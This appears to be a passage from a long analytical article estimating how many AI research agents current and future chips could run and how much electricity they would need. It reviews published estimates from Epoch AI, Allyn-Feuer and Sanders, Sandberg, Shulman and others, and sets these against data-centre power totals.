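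Growth of 4.6 times a year probably won't last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so total growth is already falling towards that rate. The change from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI expects the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, to raise capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2.

Memory is likely to remain scarce. Stacking and connecting the memory chips takes an advanced process, and the main suppliers are SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Dean expected memory and packaging to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year, with better designs supplying the rest of the increase in computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Shipped chips can also sit in a warehouse until their data centre is finished, so shipments exceed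 the number in use.

All the rates in the table leave out software improvements, which can raise the number of copies without new chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. If software improvements doubled the number of sessions per chip every year while hardware capacity grew 3.3 times, the number of copies would grow 6.6 times a year and increase tenfold in about 15 months.

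Multiplying hardware growth by the 13-fold yearly fall in prices would count some hardware gains twice, because cheaper and better chips are one reason prices fall. The number of copies that could run at a fixed level of ability probably grows faster than hardware, but nobody has separated the effect of hardware from the other causes of falling prices well enough to say how much faster. Artificial researchers who were good at improving software would speed up that growth further.

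### Tasks outside the count and customers already on the chips

A digital worker does only the tasks that AI can do, so it isn't equivalent to a person who does a whole job. If AI could do nine-tenths of a research job, measured by time, seven million digital workers would need about 780,000 people to do the remaining tenth. That is nearly 80 times the staff of the leading AI companies. Without those people, most of the digital workers would have nothing useful to do.

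The 2025 estimate also counts chips that were already in use. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day were mostly answers to ChatGPT users, and using all that capacity for research would have meant shutting down the service that pays for the chips. The 2026 estimate covers chips that belong to many companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so the first company to build a capable research machine would start with a fraction of the total.

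Other users may want a growing share of the computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a given model was growing about 3.4 times a year. At those rates, demand that started at a third of capacity would overtake it in about a year. The demand figures are rough because they come from Google's totals, one estimate for the whole industry and the consumption of heavy users at a few technology companies. If they are even roughly right, running an artificial researcher has to be worth more than any other use of its chips.

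Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, a glut of agents. If only a fifth of the computing in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. As one reader of the article pointed out, this comparison depends heavily on current prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by about 47 per cent a quarter. After five quarters at that rate, the same agents would bring in only about $110 billion to $220 billion a year. Research groups could then afford far more copies than they can now, if chip owners still found it worthwhile to run them at that price.

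## Power plants for an AGI workforce: the 2023 estimate and its rivals

Every running copy of an AGI uses power, and power stations take years to build. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that an AGI workforce would need between 30 and 3,000 one-gigawatt power stations in 2038. California generates about 30 gigawatts, and the United States about 500. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on possible successors to the transistor. They wrote the paper for an essay contest, and it did not represent OpenAI's views.

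### From working hours to gigawatts

The estimate is for AI doing a tenth of the world's paid work. It takes six steps:

1. About 5 billion people work, for a total of 10 trillion hours a year. A tenth of that is 1 trillion hours.
2. A year has 8,760 hours. If each AI worker is busy half the time, 1 trillion hours takes roughly 250 million AI workers.
3. Each worker needs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The workforce needs between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁶.
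4. An H100 delivers about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the lower figure, the workforce needs 1.25 billion H100s.
5. Each H100 uses about 2 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling. That comes to 2,500 gigawatts, or 250,000 at the higher figure.
6. By 2038, chips do 100 times as much computing with the same power. The result falls to between 25 and 2,500 gigawatts, which the paper gives as 30 and 3,000.

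Step 4 uses the speed that fits the paper's table. The paper's text gives 10¹⁵ as a more realistic figure, which would double the result.

Each AI worker in 2038 would therefore draw between 100 watts (about as much as a human body) and 10 kilowatts. Science needs far fewer workers than a tenth of the economy does. Ten million artificial researchers running continuously would need between 1 and 100 gigawatts.

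Training adds to this power demand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for the equivalent of a thousand new training runs a year, which would take between 2 and 100,000 gigawatts in 2038. At the upper end, training would use far more power than the workforce. But a research workforce could probably manage with a handful of runs a year, because anyone with the file can copy the software.

### The computing each worker needs

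The table below starts from the lower estimate of 25 gigawatts and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Power needed |
|---|---|
| AI workers are never idle | about 12 gigawatts |
| An H100 delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 50 gigawatts |
| AI does all the world's paid work | 250 gigawatts |
| Chips become only 10 times as efficient | 250 gigawatts |
| Each worker needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2,500 gigawatts |
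| Each worker needs 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 250,000 gigawatts |

The computing power needed per worker matters most because it is by far the least certain figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, well above most estimates, because they think a real neuron does about a thousand times as much computation as an artificial one and computes even when it isn't firing. They acknowledge that AGI could need much less than a brain or much more, and give a 10 per cent chance to each of ten cases, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or less to 10²⁵ or more, a billionfold range.

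The range of 30 to 3,000 power plants covers only AGI that costs less than $25 an hour to run, and so needs only a small fraction of a brain's computing. It is an estimate of how many more plants would be needed after somebody had built such an AGI.

### How electricity enters the 0.4 per cent

The estimate in the paper's title comes from multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The first two, for finding the right algorithms and for teaching machines faster than people learn, are 60 and 40 per cent. The paper gives a 16 per cent chance to running costs below $25 an hour, 60 per cent to cheap robots, and 46 per cent to enough chips and power. The last five are the chances of avoiding a long delay from regulation, caution by the AIs themselves, war, pandemics and economic depression. The product is 0.4 per cent.

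At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering and cooling an H100 chip costs about 10 cents an hour. A machine that needed 10²¹ FLOP per second would take a million of these chips, and its electricity would cost $100,000 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give cheaper energy less than a 1 per cent chance of closing the gap between this cost and one low enough for cheap AGI, and they give more efficient transistors no better odds. Better circuit design might bring a sevenfold gain in 15 years. They are almost certain that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will be because AGI turned out to need far less computing than a brain.

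The 16 per cent comes from a grid that combines the ten cases for computing with five for the price of hardware. More than half of it comes from the single case in which AGI needs no more than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The grid is also very coarse. Four of the combinations cost exactly $25 an hour by the paper's own figures, and the paper counts all four as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the 16 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the final answer from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent.

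Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 67 per cent chance that the world will build 100 gigawatts of power for AGI in time, a 33 per cent chance for 1,000 gigawatts and a 5 per cent chance for 10,000. Averaged over all their cases, the chance of enough power is 57 per cent and the chance of enough chips is 51 per cent. The chance of both is nearly as high, at 46 per cent, because futures that need many chips generally also need a lot of power.

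Power supply therefore has little effect on the claim in the paper's title. If electricity were unlimited, the 46 per cent would rise only to 51, and the final estimate would stay at about 0.4 per cent. Even if cost, chips and power were all certain to work out, the estimate would be only about 5 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about algorithms, learning, robots, regulation and war.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state that an AGI as intelligent as a person, which wrote well-cited scientific papers but needed an outsized amount of computing, would not count as transformative, so their title is not a forecast about science. A laboratory might be willing to pay $200 an hour for such a machine, and would not need the robots for most thinking work.

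### What has changed since 2023

Chip supply has grown much faster than the paper's starting point would suggest. In early 2023 NVIDIA made perhaps a million A100s' worth of AI chips a year, or about 300,000 H100s' worth by the paper's comparison. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents from all makers, which is about 50 years of NVIDIA's output at the early 2023 rate.

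The lower estimate is equivalent to 1.25 billion H100s. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, it would reach that number in 2030. At the same rate, it would reach the higher estimate, which is a hundred times as large, in 2035. Growth may well slow, but the paper's deadline was 2038.

The estimate of 2 kilowatts per H100 is also out of date. The January 2026 figures imply about a third of that, 670 watts per H100-equivalent, across all the chips in use. Part of the gap comes from newer chips that do more with each watt, and part may come from the paper's generous allowance for cooling. Either way, a threefold gain in under three years is a good start on a hundredfold gain in fifteen, but it isn't enough by itself. At 670 watts each, 1.25 billion H100-equivalents would still take about 840 gigawatts.

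The biggest change is in the computing each worker needs. At 30 tokens a second, GPT-5 probably needs at most about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about 1/500 of the low end of the paper's range. Each session takes up more hardware than that computing alone would require, because memory often runs out before processing capacity does. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers on about 480,000 H100-equivalents works out to roughly 46 watts per worker.

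At that rate, 1 trillion hours of work a year would take about 16 gigawatts, which is less than the paper's lower estimate even without better chips. Across Epoch AI's wide interval, the figure ranges from under 1 gigawatt to nearly 300. A major limitation is that a digital worker does only the tasks that AI can already do. GPT-5 is not an AGI, and the best models of 2026 use much more hardware per session. But a machine that does useful research work evidently doesn't need 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so the brain is a poor starting point for a forecast about science.

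Other parts of the estimate have held up better. By the paper's figures, a gas or coal plant still takes about four years to build and a nuclear plant about ten, and a larger supply of chips does not shorten those times. A single site that needs 10 gigawatts must also get all of that power in one region.

### A 20-watt brain and a 10-terawatt computer

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking machines were a long way off because a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10,000 gigawatts), about half of all the power humanity used. He put the brain at 10 watts, which would make the computer a trillion times less efficient. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

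Krauss did not explain which model of the brain he assumed, so Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked backwards from his figure of 10 terawatts. The average computer of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That rate falls within the range Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later chose for the brain.

The 10-terawatt estimate was so high mainly because it assumed ordinary computers. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics chip that Sandberg mentions, already used only 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, so the same 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would have taken about 16 gigawatts. On H100s, they would take 0.4 gigawatts by the 2023 paper's figures. Krauss's forecast of 120 years also assumed too slow a rate of improvement. Sandberg cites a doubling time of 1.57 years, which would shorten the forecast to about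 63 years if the trend could continue for that long.

Sandberg's main reply was that AI need not copy the brain. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour, while a computer does it in microseconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 250-watt computer would use a quarter of a joule even if it took a millisecond. The brain is very efficient at what neurons do, but a person sorts the list in conscious steps that each take a second or so, and all the neurons keep running in the meantime.

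Even simulating neurons can be made more efficient. The standard detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations for each millisecond of activity, while a simpler one takes 13 and often behaves much the same. Hardware designed for the job can improve efficiency by another factor of 10 or 100.

The brain also spends more than a third of its energy keeping neurons and their supporting cells alive and ready, and only about 13 per cent on firing. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. If each firing of a neuron erases about one bit, as one simple model suggests, the brain's processing could in principle run on less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since nobody knows how to build anything that efficient.

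The reply removes Krauss's reason for confidence without offering another estimate. The brain shows only that 20 watts can be enough, and Sandberg accepts that other systems might use far more or far less energy to do the same work.

### The doubt on LessWrong

In March 2025 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, asked whether the world had enough energy for AGI. The post, *Is AGI actually that likely to take off given the world energy consumption?*, assumes 3 watt-hours for each exchange with GPT-3 and 30,000 terawatt-hours of world energy a year. It concludes that the world could sustain at most 10¹⁵ exchanges a year, enough for about 33 billion users each having a hundred exchanges a day.

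The division is wrong by a factor of ten. Thirty thousand terawatt-hours is 3 × 10¹⁶ watt-hours, enough for 10¹⁶ exchanges, or about 330 billion users. It is also roughly the world's annual electricity use, not its total energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give world energy demand as 633 exajoules a year, or about 176,000 terawatt-hours.

The 3 watt-hour figure also looks high, at least for newer chips. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a 500-token answer takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 working at a tenth of its 16-bit peak would finish in under two seconds and use about 1 watt-hour, even if it drew 2 kilowatts. The 33 billion users are four times the number of people alive, so even the post's own estimate gives little reason to expect a shortage.

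The companion post, *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, makes a stronger case. It uses OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that apparently took more than 1 kilowatt-hour for each task in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that rate, the world's electricity would be enough for 30 trillion tasks a year, and this time the division is correct. The author guesses that human-level tasks would take at least a hundred times as much energy, which leaves 300 billion a year, or about 820 million a day. The energy industry employs 67 million people, 32 million of them in fossil fuels. AGI might therefore use the industry's entire output to do little more work than its employees do.

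The comparison with human workers depends on how much work each task represents. If each task replaces a full day of human work, the machines do the work of 820 million people, 12 times the industry's workforce. If each replaces five minutes, which is closer to the time a puzzle takes, they do the work of fewer than 9 million, and the doubt would be justified.

But 100 kilowatt-hours for five minutes' work would cost $7 in electricity alone, or $84 an hour. Few employers would pay that to replace an ordinary worker, so AI that used this much electricity would not spread widely enough to use up the world's supply. The hundredfold increase is also a guess, based on how few puzzles in a harder set the models of early 2025 could solve.

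The post's figures for energy and money don't fit together either. It gives o3's price as $200 a task and its energy use as 1 kilowatt-hour. At the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume for an H100, $200 rents 80 hours of chip time, which would use about 160 kilowatt-hours. Either most of the price covered something other than chip time, or the energy figure was far too low.

The author corrected several numbers after posting, including a rise in cost that was 5,000-fold, not 500-fold. One reader replied that a new ability may be extremely expensive in the first models that have it but not in later ones. Epoch AI's price data support the reader. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a $200 task costs a little over $1 two years later. The reader also cited METR's finding that models are far cheaper than people when they succeed. The author's best point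 was the reply that failed attempts also cost money, and there may be many of them on long tasks.

### Energy as a small part of the wage

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, also starts from how little power the brain uses, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Krauss. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he asks what would happen if computers became as efficient as brains. The brain's 20 watts would cost about a seventh of a cent an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, so the electricity would cost a negligible fraction of what such work is worth.

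The argument holds even with much less efficient hardware. The artificial worker that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe for 2038 would use between 0.7 and 70 cents of electricity an hour. An artificial researcher worth $100 an hour could draw 1.4 megawatts, as much power as 70,000 human brains, before its electricity cost as much as it earned.

Ten million machine researchers at 1.4 megawatts each would need 14,000 gigawatts, about four times all the electricity the world generates. Their work would be valuable enough for their operators to outbid nearly every other customer long before demand reached that level, but further growth would have to wait for new power plants. More efficient machines would mostly remove this constraint. At 100 watts each, ten million would need 1 gigawatt, which their operators could buy.

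Shulman expects the energy supply to grow quickly once AI and robots do the building. The best solar panels return the energy used to make them in less than a year, and he thinks improved ones could let the energy supply double every month or so. But that estimate leaves out the land and cables that panels need and the factories to make more of them, and the robots don't exist yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect investors to build gradually and wait for results, as they did with self-driving cars.

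Even the 2023 estimate includes an optimistic case with easily enough power for science. In 2023 the world was adding about 30 gigawatts of average solar output a year, and 20 per cent annual growth would raise that to more than 1,000 gigawatts a year by 2043. Ten million machine researchers at 10 kilowatts each would need 100 gigawatts, or a little over three years of additions at the 2023 rate. Data centres would also need batteries or other power plants to run at night.

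### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Shulman regards this as the hardest limit to overcome. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of it would give everyone alive about a million watts, enough for 50,000 brain-sized minds per person at 20 watts each. Nuclear plants could in theory supply as much, but all their heat would be added to what the Earth already absorbs from the sun, and enough of them would eventually boil the oceans. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground and sea would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

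Nachtrieb and Smith give a formula for checking how far off this is, based on the fact that the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. By their formula, warming the Earth by one degree through waste heat alone would take about 95 times the energy humanity uses now, all of it from fuels. This ignores carbon dioxide and climate feedbacks, which would make the warming larger. The 3,000 power plants in the 2023 paper's higher estimate would warm the Earth by less than two thousandths of a degree. Shulman's million watts per person would warm it by about four degrees if it all came from nuclear plants.

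Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its use is growing by 15 per cent a year, although the first figure appears to cover all data centres. At that rate, AI alone would reach the one-degree mark in about 70 years. An AGI with the computing needs that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ascribe to a brain would get there much sooner. They calculate that a hundred million such machines, running on 2023 chips, would give off about as much heat as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

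Shulman would get around the limit by moving the computers into space, where sunlight is plentiful and chips can radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. Scientific research would suit orbit fairly well because its product is information, such as the design for a new drug, which can be transmitted to Earth.

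## Electricity used by AI agents and data centres today

A short chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. A task given to a coding agent probably uses more than a hundred watt-hours, though nobody has published a direct measurement for the leading models. Artificial researchers would work much more like coding agents than chatbots, so the figures for chat are a poor basis for estimating how much energy they would need.

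### What a watt-hour figure counts

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses for a single task. Those for a short chat answer run from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of 100. Some of the spread comes from the size of the model, and some from what each estimate counts:

- the AI chips that produce the answer
- the rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and memory
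- machines that stand idle so that the service can cope with busy hours and breakdowns
- cooling and power conversion in the building

Google found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in its own data centres in 2025. AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of that, or about 0.14 watt-hours, idle machines for 10 per cent, and other server parts and the building for the rest. Google's count for the active chips alone was lower, at 0.10 watt-hours, partly because it covered busier machines in especially efficient data centres. Most estimates count the chips and the server, but Bahi found only one that fully counted idle machines.

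OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain the method. Microsoft Research modelled a large service and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Bahi found five estimates for the default models of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a similar service, all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The LessWrong post's figure of 3 watt-hours matches an estimate from 2023 and is about ten times too high for a short answer today.

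### Why a chat answer says little about an agent

| Task | Central estimate (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41 to 1,200 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200 to 5,900 |

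These are Bahi's figures. The last three are the weakest because they come from the logs of two people, who multiplied the tokens their agents used by an estimated energy per token.

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the electricity that Australian universities use for AI. In their model, the median request takes 0.297 watt-hours, close to the companies' figures, but the mean is 0.797 because the top 10 per cent of requests account for about 58 per cent of the energy. Multiplying the median by 100 to estimate the energy of 100 requests therefore gives about 30 watt-hours, when the expected total is about 80.

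Agents widen the gap, because one instruction from a person can set off many calls to the model, often with long documents attached. In Garland and Heneghan's scenario for 2030, agents' share of a university's AI electricity rises from 8 to 78 per cent. A university with 20,000 students uses 287 megawatt-hours a year in this scenario, while multiplying the number of messages people send by the median energy per message gives 19. The scenario is based on guesses about how people will use agents, so the fifteenfold gap is only an illustration. The gap may be larger for research, because the scenario includes only about two model calls per message.

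A coding agent makes many more calls. In *AgentStop* (2026), a coding task could take 50 to 60 calls over eight to ten minutes. Failed coding tasks used about 3 watt-hours each, nearly nine times as much as failed attempts to answer a question using the web. These measurements are of a small model on consumer hardware, which helps explain why they are so far below 150 watt-hours.

Each agent call also includes far more context than a chat query. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent has 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens. A typical chat query has about 1,000 tokens of context and produces about 100. About 63,000 of the agent's context tokens are already cached, so the chips only have to process about 5,000 new ones.

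One of the analysts in Bahi's database estimates that a million tokens take 1,950 watt-hours to write, 390 to read for the first time and 39 to reread from the cache. At those rates, the median Copilot request would use:

- 2.5 watt-hours to reread the cached text
- 2.0 watt-hours to read the new text
- 0.5 watt-hours to write the output

The total is about 5 watt-hours, and the visible output accounts for a tenth of it. Thirty such requests would use 150 watt-hours, the same as Bahi's figure for a delegated task. But no company has disclosed how much energy rereading takes. The other analyst gives a range of 1 to 25 per cent of the energy of fresh reading, so the request could use between 2.7 and 8.6 watt-hours.

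Using several agents on one task tends to take more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured the energy used by different set-ups on software tasks. A model without an agent used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and a group of agents never used the least. A large team of artificial researchers might therefore use more energy per result than a single agent, unless the team succeeds at things the single agent can't do.

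### Watts per digital worker

Another approach is to divide the power the chips draw by the number of workers they could support. The figures in this part are calculated from published estimates, and nobody has measured them directly.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI ran its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 7 million digital workers. Suppose each H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling:

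480,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 670 megawatts

670 megawatts ÷ 7 million workers ≈ 96 watts each

Over 24 hours, that comes to 2.3 kilowatt-hours per digital worker, which costs about 16 cents at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The result depends heavily on the number of workers, which is uncertain.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Digital workers | Watts each | Kilowatt-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 400,000 | 1,700 | 40 |
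| Median | 7 million | 96 | 2.3 |
| High end | 300 million | 2 | 0.05 |

The 1.4 kilowatts is about right for actual H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus site had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which is why The Decoder's figures for all the world's AI chips imply only 670 watts per H100-equivalent, and 46 watts per digital worker. OpenAI had a mixture of old and new chips, so it probably used between 46 and 96 watts per digital worker.

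The 2.3 kilowatt-hours is close to Bahi's figure of 2.15 kilowatt-hours for a developer's day with coding agents. The agreement is partly luck, because a developer's agents may do more or less work in a day than one digital worker.

The calculation matches Altman's figure for the energy of a chat message much less closely. ChatGPT handled roughly 4 billion messages a day and produced about four-fifths of OpenAI's tokens. If it also used four-fifths of the 670 megawatts, each message took about 3.2 watt-hours, nearly ten times Altman's figure. Even at 670 watts per H100-equivalent, each message took about 1.5 watt-hours. The calculation overstates real use by assuming that every chip draws full power all day. Altman's figure may also leave out idle machines, and it dates from before GPT-5, which often reasons at length. Still, the gap is so large that 96 watts could easily be several times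 too high.

The same calculation for 2026 requires the rate of electricity use of the chips behind Epoch AI's count of 33 million to 171 million agents running at once. Those were about 33 million GB300s, if NVIDIA's results are a fair guide to how many agents each chip can serve.

NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 61,400 per megawatt, so each chip draws about 940 watts. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, that figure covers only the chip and its memory. Google's data centres used 1.72 times as much energy in total as their AI chips did. At that ratio, each GB300 needs 1.6 kilowatts and all of them need about 53 gigawatts. That is between 310 and 1,600 watts per agent, or 7 to 39 kilowatt-hours a day.

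The total is plausible. Dean forecast for *AI 2027* that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 670 watts each, they would need 67 gigawatts. They would need about 37 gigawatts if chips became a third more efficient each year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for the leading sites.

An agent in the 2026 count needs more power than a 2025 digital worker partly because it is based on a much larger model with a much longer context. Li and Bye count each agent as a little over four employees, so one employee's worth of work takes between 75 and 380 watts. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro would need only about 28 watts, if that model were good enough for the research.

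These calculations leave out training. OpenAI had about 620,000 more H100-equivalents that trained models and ran experiments. Including their power would raise the figure for each of the 7 million digital workers from 96 to 220 watts. The calculations also leave out the people, laboratories and equipment needed for tasks that AI can't do. They cover only the energy used to supply research labour, which may be a small part of the energy used by a research project.

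### A Turing test with an energy meter

In *Can machines think efficiently?*, Winchell (2025) proposes making energy use part of the Turing test. In his "energy efficient imitation game", a liar and a truth-teller answer an interrogator's questions through an intermediary. The liar tries to pass for the truth-teller, and a machine then takes the liar's part, as in Turing's version. The interrogator also sees how much energy each player spent on each answer.

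Winchell, who works at Google, argues that text alone can't always distinguish people from machines, because both can produce exactly the same words. A person could also copy out a machine's answer. He wants the test to make people also consider the resources used to produce an answer. A language model and a pocket calculator can both add 34,957 to 70,764, but using the language model wastes energy.

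The test needs a meter that works on both people and machines, which Winchell calls a psychoergometer. He admits that such a meter is impossible in practice, but suggests that a device measuring part of the energy might allow an approximate version of the game.

Even a perfect energy meter might not help the interrogator much with the questions that matter for science. Suppose it counted only the human brain's 20 watts. A person who takes five seconds to describe their hair uses about 0.03 watt-hours, a twelfth of what a short chatbot answer takes, so the interrogator could identify the machine. But after a minute of thought, the person has used as much as the chatbot. A chemist who thinks about a hard problem for 15 minutes uses 5 watt-hours, about the same as Bahi's figure for an answer from a reasoning model, so the interrogator could no longer tell them apart by energy.

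The result would also depend on which energy uses were counted, as it does for chatbots. A brain uses most of its power whether or not it is answering a question, and the rest of the body needs energy to stay alive. Winchell points out that storing knowledge takes energy before any question is asked, which raises the problem of how to count a scientist's education or a model's training. His test would be a reasonable way to assess whether a machine is an energy-efficient researcher, once another test had shown that it could do research.

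### The totals and the largest sites

According to Bahi, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That was about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, or 47 gigawatts on average. The total covers everything that runs in data centres, including email, video and banking. The research company Gartner estimates 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and 565 for 2026, with servers built for AI using 31 per cent of the 2026 total, or about 20 gigawatts on average.

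| Year | Source | Data-centre electricity (terawatt-hours) | Average power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IEA | 415 | 47 |
| 2025 | Gartner | 447 | 51 |
| 2026 | Gartner, forecast | 565 | 64 |
| 2030 | IEA, main projection | 945 | 108 |
| 2030 | Gartner, forecast | over 1,200 | over 137 |

The IEA's projection implies growth of about 15 per cent a year. This demand is spread unevenly between countries, because 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI. Data centres there used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

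Chat is a tiny part of these totals. A billion short answers a day would take about 14 megawatts. But if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, at 150 watt-hours per task, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data centres to use in 2026.

Science would need far fewer agents than that. One million artificial researchers would need 0.1 gigawatts at 96 watts each, or 1.6 gigawatts at the top of the range for 2026. Ten million would need between 1 and 16 gigawatts. AI servers already use more than 16 gigawatts, though most of them are used for other work.

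Individual sites are growing much faster than the total. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and early 2025, when Colossus needed 300 megawatts. The largest site now is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, slightly above the 850 or so expected from yearly doubling. A site that size could run about 600,000 artificial researchers at 1,600 watts each, or nearly 10 million at 96 watts, if it did nothing else.

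If the trend continues, the leading site will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Building the power supply takes longer than ordering the chips. A gas or coal plant takes about four years to build by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, and a site whose power use doubles every year will need 16 times as much by then. A company can reduce the problem by spreading its chips across several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this with training, where the chips have to exchange results. It should be easier with artificial researchers, since copies working on different problems have little need to be in the same building.

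### Whether power or chips run out first

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle to larger sites. They think companies can probably obtain the two million chips and $200 billion that the leading site would need in 2030, but they are less sure about the 9 gigawatts of power. Artificial Analysis also says that available power increasingly limits AI capacity, so it ranks hardware by how many agents it can serve per megawatt.

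Chips may limit the growth of AI because a few stages of their production are already close to full use. According to Epoch AI, four AI chip designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for one advanced packaging process in 2025. AI companies can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, because other industries use so little.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Power is hardest to find when a company wants several gigawatts in one place, while memory supply limits how many chips the world can make. The number of artificial researchers depends more on the world's total supply of chips than on the power available at any one site.

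Price is another reason to think that chips are a tighter limit than electricity for now. An H100 rents for roughly $2.50 an hour, and only about 10 cents of that goes on electricity. Its owner could pay five times the normal price for power and add only 40 cents to the hourly cost. Companies can therefore afford expensive ways of getting power quickly, but high prices do much less to speed up the construction of a memory-chip factory.

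AI chips alone may need more power by 2030 than the IEA projects for all data centres. The world's AI chips needed about 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Their total computing speed was growing 2.6-fold a year, according to Li. If computing per watt improves by a third each year, the power they need grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate they would need roughly 38 gigawatts by January 2028 and 140 by January 2030, compared with the IEA's projection of 108 for data centres of every kind. Either growth in computing speed will slow, efficiency will improve faster, or the IEA's projection is too low.

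Chip supply can also jump. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the TPUs it shipped, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. At 670 watts per H100-equivalent, which may be too high for such new chips, that quarter's shipments from Broadcom alone would need 1.3 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2. On this evidence, chip supply will probably limit the number of copies through 2027, and power could well become the limit after that.

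Better chips ease both limits, because a site can replace its old machines and run more agents on the same power. In NVIDIA's results, one megawatt runs 2,600 DeepSeek agents on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s, about 24 times as many. That comparison probably overstates the gain, but even a fivefold improvement would greatly help a site that can't get more power.

### Why cheaper tasks may not reduce the total

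Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 13-fold a year on five sets of tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. It also found that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast. Energy per task has also fallen quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that such a prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

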